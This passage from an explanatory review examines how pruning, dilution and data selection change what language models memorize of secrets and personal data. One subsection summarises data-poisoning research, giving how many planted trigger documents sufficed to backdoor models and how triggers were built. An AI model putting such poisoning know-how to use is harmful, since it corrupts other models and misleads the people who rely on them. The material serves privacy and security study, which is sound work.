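Hubble comes closest to testing the case where the model trains for fewer steps. The model then trains on each surviving secret as often as before but has less opportunity to forget it, and the dilution result implies that each one is at somewhat greater risk. The total number of extractable secrets still falls unless the extractable share rises at least fivefold. Even Hubble's larger model, trained on 500 billion tokens, showed little sign of memorizing secrets that appeared only once.

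Repeating the kept text is worse for the people whose records survive pruning, because the secret makes up a larger share of the corpus and the model also trains on it more often. In the experiments by Marion and colleagues, models with 124 million parameters trained for 33 billion tokens however much text was pruned, and those with 1.5 billion parameters trained for 7.6 billion, the size of the full corpus. Halving the corpus therefore doubled the number of times a model trained on each remaining text.

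| Share of the corpus kept | Passes, 124M model | Passes, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 | 1 |
| 70% | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 2 |
| 30% | 14.7 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 44 | 10 |

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found direct evidence for this effect in a membership inference experiment, where two passes over a random half of the data made records easier to detect than one pass over all of it. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often a model reproduced a string. If that rate held, a model trained for five passes would reproduce each surviving string about thirteen times as often as a model trained for one. Their models were small, so this is only a rough guide.

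After the corpus is refilled to its original size, the 200,000 surviving secrets are no more frequent than they were before pruning. But the new documents contain about 800,000 other secrets, which belong to people whose records were not in the original corpus. The developer also has to collect 2.5 trillion tokens of raw text to end up with 500 billion. If the pruning rule tends to keep pages with many secrets, such as programming tutorials, the refilled corpus could contain more secrets than the unpruned one.

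The same objection applies to dilution as a privacy measure, because a larger corpus can protect each individual better and still expose more people. Hubble compares the same planted passages in both corpora, but the extra 400 billion tokens of web text also contain real people's details, and the dilution tests do not count any of those that the model memorized. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that newer models memorize more sequences in total despite deduplication, and attributes the increase to advances in architecture and training.

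### Small fine-tuning sets

Fine-tuning shows the effect of a smaller dataset more sharply, because a typical set has thousands of examples and the model goes through it several times. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, fine-tuned models on student essays containing personal details, invented job applications, and clinical cases with a patient identifier attached. To measure memorization they split each dataset in half and trained one model on each half. For a token in the first model's half, they compute

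advantage = log P(token | model trained on it) − log P(token | model trained on the other half)

Anything the model can learn from both halves, such as how an address looks, raises both probabilities and cancels out. The remainder mostly reflects what the model learned from that one record.

Models trained on fewer examples memorized more of each one. This held on all three datasets, over more than a tenfold range of sizes, and whether the team stopped training when performance on held-out data was best or continued past that point. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues explain that each example in a small set receives a larger share of the updates, and that the model has less shared structure to learn instead of the individual examples. Memorization rose with longer training until about ten times the point of best held-out performance, then levelled off.

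In one experiment, adding ordinary data made a model memorize random numbers more strongly. The team mixed a few examples whose answer was a random four-digit number into 2,000 ordinary job applications, and also trained models on those few examples alone. When the random-number examples made up only 1 percent of the mixture, the model memorized them much more strongly than it did without the other applications. On their own, the examples contained nothing the model could generalize, so training stopped after one epoch. In the mixture, the ordinary applications kept improving the held-out loss for several more epochs, so the model saw the random numbers several more times.

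Dilution depends on how adding text changes the number of training passes a developer makes. Added text could also change that number in pretraining if the developer chooses it by average loss, since a few secrets have almost no influence on that average.

The team's remedy, also called TRAP, changes the training objective rather than the data. To the usual loss on each token it adds a penalty:

−log P(token) + w × max(0, advantage − ε)

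The weight w sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is the advantage the developer tolerates. If every token in an L-token string stays below the threshold, the model gives the string at most e^(L × ε) times the probability that the other model gives it. With ε at zero, as the team mostly set it, the string would be no more likely than under a model that had never trained on it.

An ordinary model trained on a mixture containing twenty secret numbers memorized them almost perfectly. TRAP reduced the leakage to nearly the level of an untrained model and raised the loss on held-out text by only a few thousandths. It doesn't need a list of sensitive tokens, but the released model learns from only half the data. The tests covered only fine-tuning and did not include attackers who adapt to TRAP.

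### Backdoors and the case for counting copies

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour, seems to contradict the dilution result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish. A model with a working backdoor writes normally until the phrase appears, then produces gibberish.

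The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016 percent for the largest. The attack also worked about equally well when the two smaller models were trained on half or double the usual amount of text. Its success therefore depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the corpus.

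Later work supports this for fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples over 161 runs on one 4-billion-parameter model. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. More complex behaviour may be harder to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning 0.01 percent or less of a 100-billion-token corpus produced a backdoor that activated on at most 1.4 percent of prompts after the model's later training stages.

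The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In Hubble, dilution matters while memorization is still rising with the number of copies, and by 256 copies even the smaller model had memorized the planted items almost perfectly in the larger corpus. Souly and colleagues also saw full success at 250 documents. Their tests at 100 and 250 documents could easily have missed a threshold that moved from, say, 120 to 200. Most of their larger corpora were also used to train larger models, which need fewer copies, so the effects of corpus size and model size could partly cancel. That cancellation does not explain the runs in which they changed only the amount of text.

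Learning a backdoor is also a different task from memorizing a secret. The model learns one simple rule from all 250 documents, and the gibberish is different in each, so there is no exact string to remember. Clean text can even help a model learn such a rule. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the user was called Michael. The model never did this when trained on those examples alone. With 30,000 examples in total, it did so most often, 58.7 percent of the time, when 30 percent of them were poisoned. The clean examples may teach the model when the rule does not apply. An access key has no such rule to learn, so Hubble's random identifiers are a better guide to how pruning affects its memorization.

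Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor they had planted in Pythia, much as Hubble's models forgot passages that stopped appearing. Because models forget, a developer who prunes the corpus and trains for fewer steps probably increases the risk to a surviving secret even if the number of copies stays the same, especially when the secret appears near the end of training.

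## Which documents pruning scores keep, and whether secrets survive

Hubble's smaller corpus was a random fifth of the larger one, but developers usually select text by score, which can keep or remove the kinds of pages that contain sensitive content. A score that removes most pages with phone numbers protects the people listed on them, while one that ranks programming tutorials highly makes access keys a larger share of the corpus.

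### Perplexity, EL2N and the memorization score

Marion and colleagues compared three scores. Each needs a reference model, a language model that the developer uses only to rank the text. The simplest score, perplexity, is the exponential of the reference model's average loss per token.

EL2N, short for error L2-norm, comes from research on image recognition. It measures how far the model's whole prediction is from the right answer:

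EL2N(z) = (1/t) · Σ ‖ŷⱼ − yⱼ‖

Here t is the number of tokens in the text z, and ŷⱼ lists the probability the model gives each vocabulary entry at position j. In yⱼ, the correct token has a 1 and all others have a 0. The double bars mean the square root of the summed squares. A token scores 0 if the model is certain and right, and √2, about 1.41, if it is certain and wrong. Marion and colleagues computed EL2N with partly trained models because a low score early in training suggests easy text.

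The memorization score tests for recitation. The reference model receives the first M tokens of a text and continues by greedy decoding, and the score is the share of the next N tokens that it gets right:

score(M, N) = (1/N) · Σ 1(z_{M+i} = ẑ_{M+i})

The sum runs from i = 1 to N, z is the true text, ẑ is the model's continuation, and 1(·) equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Marion and colleagues set both M and N to 32 and used reference models trained on the whole corpus.

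For each score, Marion and colleagues tried keeping only the bottom, middle or top of the ranking. The middle 30 percent, for example, runs from the 35th to the 65th percentile. The bottom of the memorization ranking contains the text that the reference model reproduces least.

The team started with 7.6 billion tokens from a May 2022 snapshot of Common Crawl that had already passed rule-based filters. They cut it to 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent, trained new models of 124 million parameters on each version, and measured perplexity on 266 million held-out tokens from the same snapshot. Ranking the training text by perplexity and keeping the middle half improved held-out perplexity by 0.97 percent over no pruning, and keeping the middle 30 percent improved it by 0.80 percent. Keeping the most predictable text gave the worst models.

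These gains required a large reference model with 52 billion parameters. Pruning with its rankings gave a result 2.2 percent better than the best result from a reference model with 124 million parameters. The method also worked for trained models of 1.5 billion parameters, improving on no pruning by up to 1.5 percent.

EL2N and the memorization score did about as well as random pruning. The memorization score worked best when it was used to keep the 70 percent of text that the reference model reproduced least, but no version of it beat the unpruned corpus. After fine-tuning on six classification tasks, a model trained on the least memorized 30 percent did better than one trained on the full corpus on five of them, though each gain was within about one standard deviation.

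That result is discouraging for privacy because it gave developers no reason to use the score designed to remove recited text. Marion and colleagues also tested only how well the pruned models performed, not what those models had memorized.

### Why one key barely changes a page's score

A document's perplexity is based on an average over all its tokens, and a secret is only a few of them. Suppose a programming tutorial has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.5, which gives a perplexity of e^2.5, or about 12.2. Now suppose that 20 of those tokens are an access key with a loss of 7 each, meaning that the model gives each correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. The average loss becomes

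(980 × 2.5 + 20 × 7) / 1,000 = 2.59

and the perplexity rises only to about 13.3. More generally, a secret of k tokens with loss ℓₖ, in a text of L tokens whose other tokens have loss ℓ, multiplies the perplexity by

exp( k(ℓₖ − ℓ) / L )

The effect of the same key therefore depends on the length of the text around it.

| Tokens in the text | Perplexity without the key | Perplexity with the key |
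|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 30.0 |
| 200 | 12.2 | 19.1 |
| 500 | 12.2 | 14.6 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| 2,048 | 12.2 | 12.7 |

The key raises the perplexity of the 1,000-token tutorial by about 9 percent, so it can cause the tutorial's removal only if the page was already within about 9 percent of the upper cut-off. The subject and style of the rest of the page almost always determine whether it is kept. For the 2,048-token sequences that Marion and colleagues scored, the margin is under 5 percent.

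Scoring fixed-length sequences also hides short pages that would look unusual on their own. A 150-token contact page with an average loss of 5 has a perplexity of about 148. If it shares a 2,048-token sequence with ordinary text that has an average loss of 2.5, the sequence has a perplexity of about 14.6. Pruning then keeps or removes the contact page along with the surrounding text.

A secret can also lower a page's perplexity. If the reference model has already memorized the key from other copies, the loss on each of the key's tokens might be 0.1, and the tutorial's perplexity then falls from 12.2 to about 11.6. The same key raises perplexity when it is new to the reference model. For most pages, neither change is large enough to affect whether pruning keeps them.

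EL2N is even less sensitive, because a single token's score cannot exceed 1.41. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, as it might within a random key, each token scores almost 1. Twenty such tokens can raise the average of a 1,000-token page by at most 0.02. A token of ordinary prose that the model confidently guesses wrong scores higher than a token of a random key.

With M and N at 32, the memorization score tests only tokens 33 to 64 of each sequence. A 20-token key at a random position in a 2,048-token sequence lies entirely within that window about 0.6 percent of the time. Otherwise, the score would show little or no sign of the key even if the reference model had memorized it perfectly.

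A developer could score short windows instead of whole documents. The 20 tokens of the key would have a perplexity of about 1,100 on their own, high enough to stand out. But many surnames, chemical formulas and product codes would also stand out, and dropping every page that contains one would remove much of the useful text.

### Quality classifiers and clustering by meaning

Many developers now rank documents with a learned quality classifier like the one used for Olmo 3. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a classifier labels documents as low, medium or high quality and the developers keep only the high group. The classifier's training examples define "quality", so they also determine which sensitive pages remain.

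*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) studied a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models. It is a linear model that learned to separate Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites from other web text, based on which words a document contains but not their order. An access key adds at most a few unfamiliar words to the several hundred in a document.

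Text whose vocabulary differs from that of Wikipedia and books scores low. When Longpre and colleagues ran the classifier on the Pile, Wikipedia scored highest, followed by books and general web pages, while biomedical papers, other academic papers and code scored low. Pruning a whole corpus by a single such ranking would remove many of the code pages where access keys are likely to be, along with much specialist science.

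But newer pipelines, including those for Olmo 3 and Beam, avoid this by ranking text within each subject. Of the text that reached them, Beam's quality classifiers kept similar shares of code (46 percent) and general English (45 percent), and a larger share of science and engineering (68 percent).

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a general quality classifier trained on judgments by the earlier model Llama 2, and a separate pipeline for finding web pages that contain mathematical deduction, scientific reasoning, or code mixed with ordinary language. A blog post that explains how to call a weather service, with a working key left in the sample code, fits the last category.

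In *Dolma*, which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report that a score based on similarity to Wikipedia rated 21.9 percent of web text as high quality, 28.5 percent as medium and 49.6 percent as low. Rule-based filters, which remove pages with little real prose, did not change these proportions. The quality, content and deduplication filters removed mostly different text, so one filter may remove a page with a secret that another keeps. If three filters worked independently and each kept half of such pages, one in eight would remain.

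Clustering by meaning compares documents with each other instead of rating them one at a time. SemDeDup (Abbas et al.) clusters documents with similar embeddings, then keeps only one document from each group of close matches within a cluster.

Pruning by embedding similarity could catch some secrets that text matching misses. The forty bloggers who adapted one weather tutorial described the same task in different words, so their posts probably have similar embeddings. A strict setting might keep only a few of the posts, and therefore few copies of the key. This benefit is accidental, since a 20-token key hardly affects the embedding of a whole post, and it disappears when the copies are in unrelated documents.

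Clustering also tends to keep unusual pages because they have no close match, so a single leaked file of medical notes would probably remain in the corpus.

### Where four kinds of sensitive page fall

The table shows how these scores would place four kinds of page. The placements are inferred from how the scores work, not measured, and they assume that each page is long enough to have its own score. EL2N would mostly follow perplexity.

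| Page | Perplexity, middle kept | Memorization score, least recited kept | One classifier modelled on Wikipedia and books | Clustering by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of leaked passwords | Usually dropped | Kept if rare | Dropped | Kept if unusual |
| Contact page | Uncertain | Usually kept | Usually dropped | Often dropped |
| Court record | Usually kept | Usually kept | Usually kept | Usually kept |
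| Scientific paper | Depends on the reference model | Kept | Often dropped | Usually kept |

A list of leaked passwords is the one case where secrets make up enough of the page to dominate its score. If half of the list's tokens have a loss of 7 and the other half, such as the names of common mail providers, have a loss of 1, the average loss is 4 and the perplexity is about 55. That is far above the tutorial's 12.2, so the list would probably rank near the top. If the list has circulated widely and the reference model has memorized it, it would rank near the bottom. Keeping the middle of the ranking would remove the list in both cases, but a partly memorized list could still fall in the middle. Keeping the least recited text would instead retain a rare list and drop a familiar one.

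Contact pages have a fixed layout filled with unpredictable names and numbers, so their perplexity could be low or high depending on how much of the text is layout. A classifier that favors encyclopedia-like text would score them low. Clustering, like MinHash, would remove some of the staff pages built from the same template.

Court records probably survive pruning best. They are long and mostly in well-formed sentences, and names, charges and addresses make up few of their tokens. There is no clear reason why any score in the table would reject them, although a person's criminal history is among the more damaging facts a model could reveal.

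The choice of reference model matters for scientific papers. Marion and colleagues found that a small reference model trained on Wikipedia produced better rankings than one trained on Common Crawl, by 0.69 percent in the best case. The Wikipedia model probably finds technical notation more surprising than a large general model does, so it would rank more papers near the top, and pruning that keeps only the middle of the ranking would remove them.

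### Personal data in high-quality and low-quality text

Longpre and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of how quality filtering affects personal data. They compared C4 documents by quality class, using a separate classifier to detect names, phone numbers, addresses and emails. High-quality documents had 1.6 to 1.8 times as many names, but fewer emails, addresses and phone numbers.

Such a quality filter would therefore reduce contact details and raise the density of names. The high-quality documents were also 1.2 to 1.3 times as long, which explains some of the extra names. If the factor refers to names per document, there were still roughly 23 to 50 percent more names per token. Many of those names must belong to public figures or fictional characters, so the increase overstates the privacy risk. But names in prose often come with facts about the person, and an attacker would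 use a name to prompt a model.

A high quality score does not mean that a document is free of personal data. Documents in the Pile had higher quality scores on average than those in C4, but they contained more personal data, particularly names, addresses and emails. Books had high quality scores and the most personal data of any part of the Pile.

Developers still have a reason to apply such filters, because they can improve a model's question answering. Longpre and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on C4 after removing the lowest-quality documents. Removing the worst 9 percent improved question answering by 2.5 percent on average, and removing 54 percent still improved it by 0.7 percent. The gains were largest on academic and biomedical questions, even though text from those fields tends to score low. The share of specialist documents that a filter removes therefore poorly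 predicts what the model will know.

Longpre and colleagues did not count passwords or access keys, and their personal-data figures come from one classifier applied to C4, a 2019 web crawl. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) presents JQL, a quality scorer for many languages. The paper assumes that JQL can generally isolate personal data but does not measure how well it does so. The C4 results support that assumption for contact details and contradict it for names.

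*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts emails, phone numbers and IP addresses in ten corpora. It found a large amount of personal data in mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual web corpus, even after adjusting for size. But the corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a quality score.

Developers do not rely on quality scores to protect privacy. Llama 3's developers separately removed websites with large amounts of personal data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes masking email and public IP addresses for the public release, as well as quality filtering. Soldaini and colleagues ran a separate search for personal data in Dolma.

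### Measures of memorization that disagree

Pruning by the memorization score assumes that the text a model reproduces most easily is the text it has memorized most. Ghosh, Das and colleagues found that the same strings can rank in the opposite order under other definitions of memorization (*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, 2025, revised 2026).

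The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on strings from a formal language. This is an artificial language whose strings, here sequences of digits, follow fixed rules with known probabilities. Some strings occur much more often than others, as in natural text. The team tracked three strings of decreasing frequency and recorded the epoch at which the model began to memorize each one, according to three definitions:

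- Under the recollection measure, memorization begins when the model's loss on the string falls below a fixed threshold, here 0.2.
- Under the counterfactual measure, it begins when the loss falls below that of a model trained for the same number of epochs without the string.
- Under the contextual measure, which Ghosh and colleagues introduce, it begins when the loss falls below the lowest value that the model trained without the string ever reaches.

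Their contextual score for a string s is

(lowest loss on s without training on s − loss on s after training on it) / (lowest loss on s without training on s)

Measured by recollection, the model memorized the most frequent string at epoch 6, the middle one at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. The other two measures reversed this order. Frequent strings share many of their rules with other strings, so a model predicts them well even if it has never trained on them. Its loss on a frequent string therefore has to fall further before the string counts as memorized under either measure. In another language, the two less frequent strings tied under the counterfactual measure, so the order does not always reverse.

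The memorization score used by Marion and colleagues measures how well a model can reproduce a text. Keeping the documents with the lowest scores would therefore tend to remove common, predictable strings and keep rare ones that a model could not have produced without seeing them, including secrets with few copies.

Ghosh and colleagues also examined strings that Pythia 1B can reproduce after training on a deduplicated corpus. They tested OLMo-1B, which was trained on Dolma instead of the Pile, on 10,000 of these strings. OLMo-1B reproduced 52 percent of them with at least 90 percent accuracy, and in 39 percent of cases it matched or beat Pythia. They conclude that many such strings are predictable from context and that recollection measures overstate privacy risks.

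Two details weaken that conclusion. First, the Pile and Dolma both include GitHub code, Wikipedia, old books and Common Crawl pages, so OLMo-1B may have memorized some of the same text instead of predicting it. Second, the team reports finding no sensitive personal data in the recited strings, but one of its printed examples is a software licence with a programmer's name and email address. The programmer presumably published these deliberately, but a recitation test would find a leaked address in the same way.

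The team also proposes memorization-aware training, which drops strings during training rather than pruning once beforehand. After each epoch, it measures the share of test strings whose loss has risen since the previous epoch, then leaves out the same share of training strings, starting with those that have the lowest loss. A string returns if the model begins to forget it.

Ghosh and colleagues compared memorization-aware training with pruning in the style of Marion and colleagues. For the pruning, they ranked the training strings by perplexity and trained separate models on the bottom, middle and top 33 percent. Memorization-aware training gave a lower average test loss, a more even loss across test strings and less contextual memorization than any of those three models. It also did better than deduplication, which equalizes the number of copies but not how easily a model memorizes each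 string.

This is unusually direct evidence on pruning, because it measures memorization after selecting text by an efficiency score. But it comes from one model and one artificial language, with training sets of at most 1,024 strings and no secrets. The team also pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on natural text in five languages and on Shakespeare, but for those runs it reports only test loss, not memorization. The loss became more even but was slightly higher on average, except on Shakespeare.

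The method might help less with secrets than with ordinary text. A random key has a high loss at first, so the program keeps training on it while dropping easier strings, which would make the key a larger share of the training text. The program drops the key only after the model has learned it well enough for the key's loss to fall. That would limit how strongly the model memorizes the key but would not prevent the model from learning it.

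## How removing some text changes memorization of the rest

Removing some strings from the training data can change how well a model memorizes the others, because it stores all of them in the same weights. If those weights have little capacity left, deleting thousands of copies of a software licence could free enough for the model to memorize someone's phone number. The risk depends on how much the model can store and on which strings it stores when it cannot store them all.

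### Capacity in bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues measure memorization by how far a model can compress a string. A compression program that uses a language model's predictions needs about −log₂ p bits for a string to which the model gives probability p, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. Part of that saving comes from knowing the language in general. To remove that part, the team compares the trained model with a reference model that has seen far more text, and counts only the difference:

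memorized bits = log₂ P(x | trained model) − log₂ P(x | reference model)

A negative difference counts as zero. For example, a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits contains 128 bits, and a reference model that does no better than chance gives it a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. If the trained model gives it a probability of 2⁻⁸ (1 in 256), it has memorized 120 of the 128 bits. An attacker would have a 50% chance of seeing the key within about 180 queries.

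Morris and colleagues measured capacity, the most a model can memorize in total, by training models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 random tokens. The models memorized small datasets completely, but with larger ones the total levelled off at 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, so the figure depends somewhat on the method.

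At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The team mentions a model of that size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. Nearly everything in the corpus therefore has to compete for space, and if the strings are independent of each other, n of them can take up on average no more than

capacity / n

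bits each. Pruning the corpus to half as many strings doubles this limit.

Removing some training text can have a surprising effect on how a model memorizes the secrets that remain. Suppose a model with one million parameters, which can store 3.6 million bits, trains only on random 128-bit keys and spreads its capacity evenly over them.

| Keys in the training data | Bits stored per key | Chance of producing a given key in one query |
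|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 36 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 50,000 | 72 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 30,000 | 120 | 1 in 256 |
| 28,000 | all 128 | nearly certain |

The model stores about the same number of bits in every row. With 100,000 keys, it leaks none of them because it stores only part of each one. Pruning the set to 30,000 keys makes every remaining key extractable.

Real models do not spread their capacity evenly, and filling it takes a lot of training. The random-data runs lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 250 passes over the largest dataset, which had 8 million sequences. Even so, the model memorized only about 55 percent as much of that dataset as it did of smaller ones. A pretraining run makes one or a few passes over most of its text. For a secret that occurs once, the number of times the model trains on it probably limits memorization more than the model's capacity does.

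The team also trained models on web text, cut into 64-token sequences and carefully deduplicated. Each document's share of the memorized total again shrank as the dataset grew. Given the first 32 tokens, models trained on very small datasets completed every training sequence. Models trained on large datasets completed training sequences no more often than sequences they had never seen.

Shrinking the dataset also made membership inference much easier. The team scored a simple loss-based attack on a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack scored 55 on one dataset and 96 on another one-ninth the size. Against a model with 124 million parameters, it scored 53 and 98. These results agree with Hubble's dilution effect, although the team was testing a formula for predicting membership inference, not studying pruning.

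### Documents with rare words

The average share of capacity hides large differences between documents. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English text than it could memorize and looked at which sequences it had memorized anyway. Since they had removed all duplicates, copy count could not be the reason. They gave each sequence d a rarity score,

(1/|d|) · Σ log( |D| / count of word w in the dataset )

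where the sum runs over the words of d, |d| is their number and |D| is the size of the dataset. Among the sequences the model had memorized at all, those with rarer words were the more strongly memorized. The sequence with the highest rarity score was a Japanese sentence about a hostel, which had slipped into the English data. The model could recite all of it after seeing a single token. Of the twenty most memorized sequences, seventeen contained words in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew.

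Models tend to memorize stray foreign sentences partly because nothing else in the training data resembles them. Language filters may therefore have a side effect that nobody seems to have measured. If a filter removes 95 percent of the Slovak pages from an English corpus, the words on the remaining pages become rarer, and the model may memorize those pages more firmly than if the filter had kept all the Slovak. That would increase the privacy risk to people named on them.

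The result is harder to apply to access keys. A tokenizer splits a key into short fragments, most of which also occur in ordinary text, so mainly their order is unusual. Unusual surnames and foreign street names are closer to the kind of text the team found. The experiment also used a very small model, and the team warns that its results may not generalize to other datasets or training setups.

### Pruning that makes a model remember more

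Some researchers prune data to increase memorization. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) study facts, which developers usually want a model to remember. They define memorization of facts in terms of information and ask how close a model's accuracy gets to the limit its capacity allows. Accuracy falls short of that limit whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can hold, and the gap is larger when a few facts are very common and most are rare.

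The table of keys helps explain the first part of this finding. A model that stores a third of each fact answers almost no questions correctly, even though it has used all its storage capacity. It would answer more questions correctly if it stored a third of the facts completely.

Suppose a corpus mentions one million facts, and the k-th most common fact occurs 1,000,000/k times. The 1,000 most common facts then account for 52 percent of all mentions, the next 99,000 for 32 percent, and the remaining 900,000, which occur ten times or fewer each, for 16 percent. If the model can store only the 100,000 most common facts, about half of the mentions it trains on are of 1,000 facts that it would have learned from far fewer mentions, and about a sixth are of facts that it cannot retain.

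Ye and colleagues therefore use only the training loss to select data that contains fewer facts with more even frequencies. Loss can guide this selection because it falls early for common facts and stays high for facts the model fails to learn. According to the lay summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts that are "just taking up space without being learnable" and gives more weight to rarer facts that the model can still learn.

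On partly synthetic data with facts that are hard to guess, the method raised accuracy to the capacity limit. A second test used models pretrained from scratch on Wikipedia text with labelled facts about people, places and other entities. A model with 110 million parameters memorized 1.3 times as many of these facts after pruning as after standard training. This matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset, and the smaller model's general language ability did not suffer.

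This is the clearest evidence that pruning can increase the total amount a model memorizes, not only the share. If the method had dropped half the facts, for example, a total 1.3 times as large would mean the model memorized the remaining facts at 2.6 times the previous rate.

Experiments that add facts instead of removing them support the idea of competition. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) reports teaching an 8-billion-parameter model invented facts through LoRA, the small set of added weights described earlier. With few facts, the model recalled nearly all of them. As the number grew, its errors rose towards the level of random guessing among ten answers. A larger set of added weights delayed the rise but did not prevent it. The facts were independent of each other, so the most likely reason for the errors is that the facts competed for space.

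### Whether personal facts would benefit

A person's phone number is a fact, just as a city's population is, so a method that frees a model's capacity to memorize facts could also lead it to memorize phone numbers. Ye and colleagues' loss-based selection would probably treat personal data differently depending on how many times it appears in the training data.

A phone number that occurs on one page belongs with the 900,000 rare facts in the example. The model would not learn it in ordinary training, so its loss would stay high and the method would tend to drop it, which protects its owner. A local councillor's home address, repeated on thirty pages about planning disputes, is more likely to count as rare but learnable, and the method would give it extra weight. The risk would therefore rise for people whose details appear on perhaps ten to a hundred pages and fall for those whose details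 appear once. The exact range would depend on the size of the model.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also describes a frequency cut-off, with each model memorizing facts above it and missing those below. Larger models have a lower cut-off, but even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the subfield and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds a similar pattern across research topics: as models get smaller, they lose the rarest topics first. It estimates that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 90 percent on a topic as rare as preventing school dropout in rural areas.

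Both results are reassuring about people mentioned only a few times, but neither is conclusive. *Predictable Confabulations* compared existing models and did not vary frequency in training, so it cannot show that frequency causes the pattern. Asking a question is also a weak way to extract memorized text, as the tests of Hubble's planted identifiers showed.

If a pruned model can match one ten times its size, its cut-off for learning rare facts presumably moves towards the larger model's. A 110-million-parameter model could then learn some personal facts that were previously too rare for it. Ye and colleagues counted facts about Wikipedia's subjects, most of whom are public, so their 1.3-fold gain cannot be applied directly to private individuals. But pruning also helped with their partly synthetic facts, which were hard to guess, as phone numbers are, so the effect does not seem to require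 facts that are useful for predicting other text.

Most pruning in practice uses methods, such as quality classifiers and perplexity pruning, that score documents or sequences rather than identify facts the model fails to learn. If such a method happened to keep many rare facts, it could leave the model just as overloaded as before.

### A threshold in the data mix

Changing the mix of text in the training data can abruptly change what a model memorizes. In 2025, researchers trained models on biographies made of random facts, mixed with structurally more complex text. When biographies made up too small a share of the mix, the models memorized almost none of them, even after long training. Above a certain share, the models memorized them quickly. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes this as a reallocation of finite capacity, because changing the mix changes how much each unit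 of capacity reduces the loss.

A language model has limited capacity and fills it first with the information that reduces its loss most. Storing one bit of a biography saves one bit of loss each time that biography appears, so the bit's value is proportional to the biography's frequency. Patterns in the other text vary in value. Basic grammar helps with nearly every sentence, while some patterns help with only one in a million. The model stores the biographies only if they are worth more than the least valuable pattern it would otherwise store. When all biographies have the same frequency, they become worth storing at the same point, so memorization jumps.

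By this account, a larger model has room for patterns of less value, so it begins to store biographies when they make up a smaller share of the mix. The researchers found that this threshold follows a power law in model size, and they note that a mix that suits large models may not suit small ones.

Because of the threshold, a modest change in the corpus can have a large effect on how much a model memorizes of one kind of content. Suppose staff directories make up 0.1 percent of a corpus, the threshold for a given model is 0.2 percent, and a filter removes 60 percent of the other text but leaves the directories alone. Their share rises to about 0.25 percent, and the model begins to memorize them. A quality classifier that rejects most contact pages would instead lower their share. These numbers are invented, and real directories differ so much in frequency that memorization would probably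 rise gradually rather than suddenly. Still, a developer who tested two levels of pruning on either side of such a threshold could wrongly conclude that a little more pruning is harmless.

### Removing the most exposed records

Deleting particular records can also raise the risk for others. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers, which usually memorize only outliers, meaning examples unlike the rest of the data. When they removed the layer of outliers most vulnerable to a privacy attack and trained again, other examples that had been safe became vulnerable to it. They conclude that deleting one person's data on request could harm the privacy of others, and that defences without a formal privacy guarantee are unlikely to work. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in machine learning, explains that the model memorizes other records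 more strongly to make up for the missing information.

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues looked for the same effect in text. They inserted email addresses from the Enron archive, a collection of one company's emails, into a small set of Wikipedia passages, using each address exactly once. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on these passages, prompted it with 25,000 short snippets of web text and searched its output for the addresses. They then deleted every address they had found, fine-tuned the original GPT-2-XL again on the remaining data and repeated the prompts.

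The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but others appeared for the first time. The researchers needed four rounds of deletion before the prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Retraining a model on the same data gives slightly different results each time, so some new addresses would appear by chance. To test whether chance explained the result, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models without deleting anything. In all five trials, the models trained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than the models trained without one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though five trials cannot show how large the effect is.

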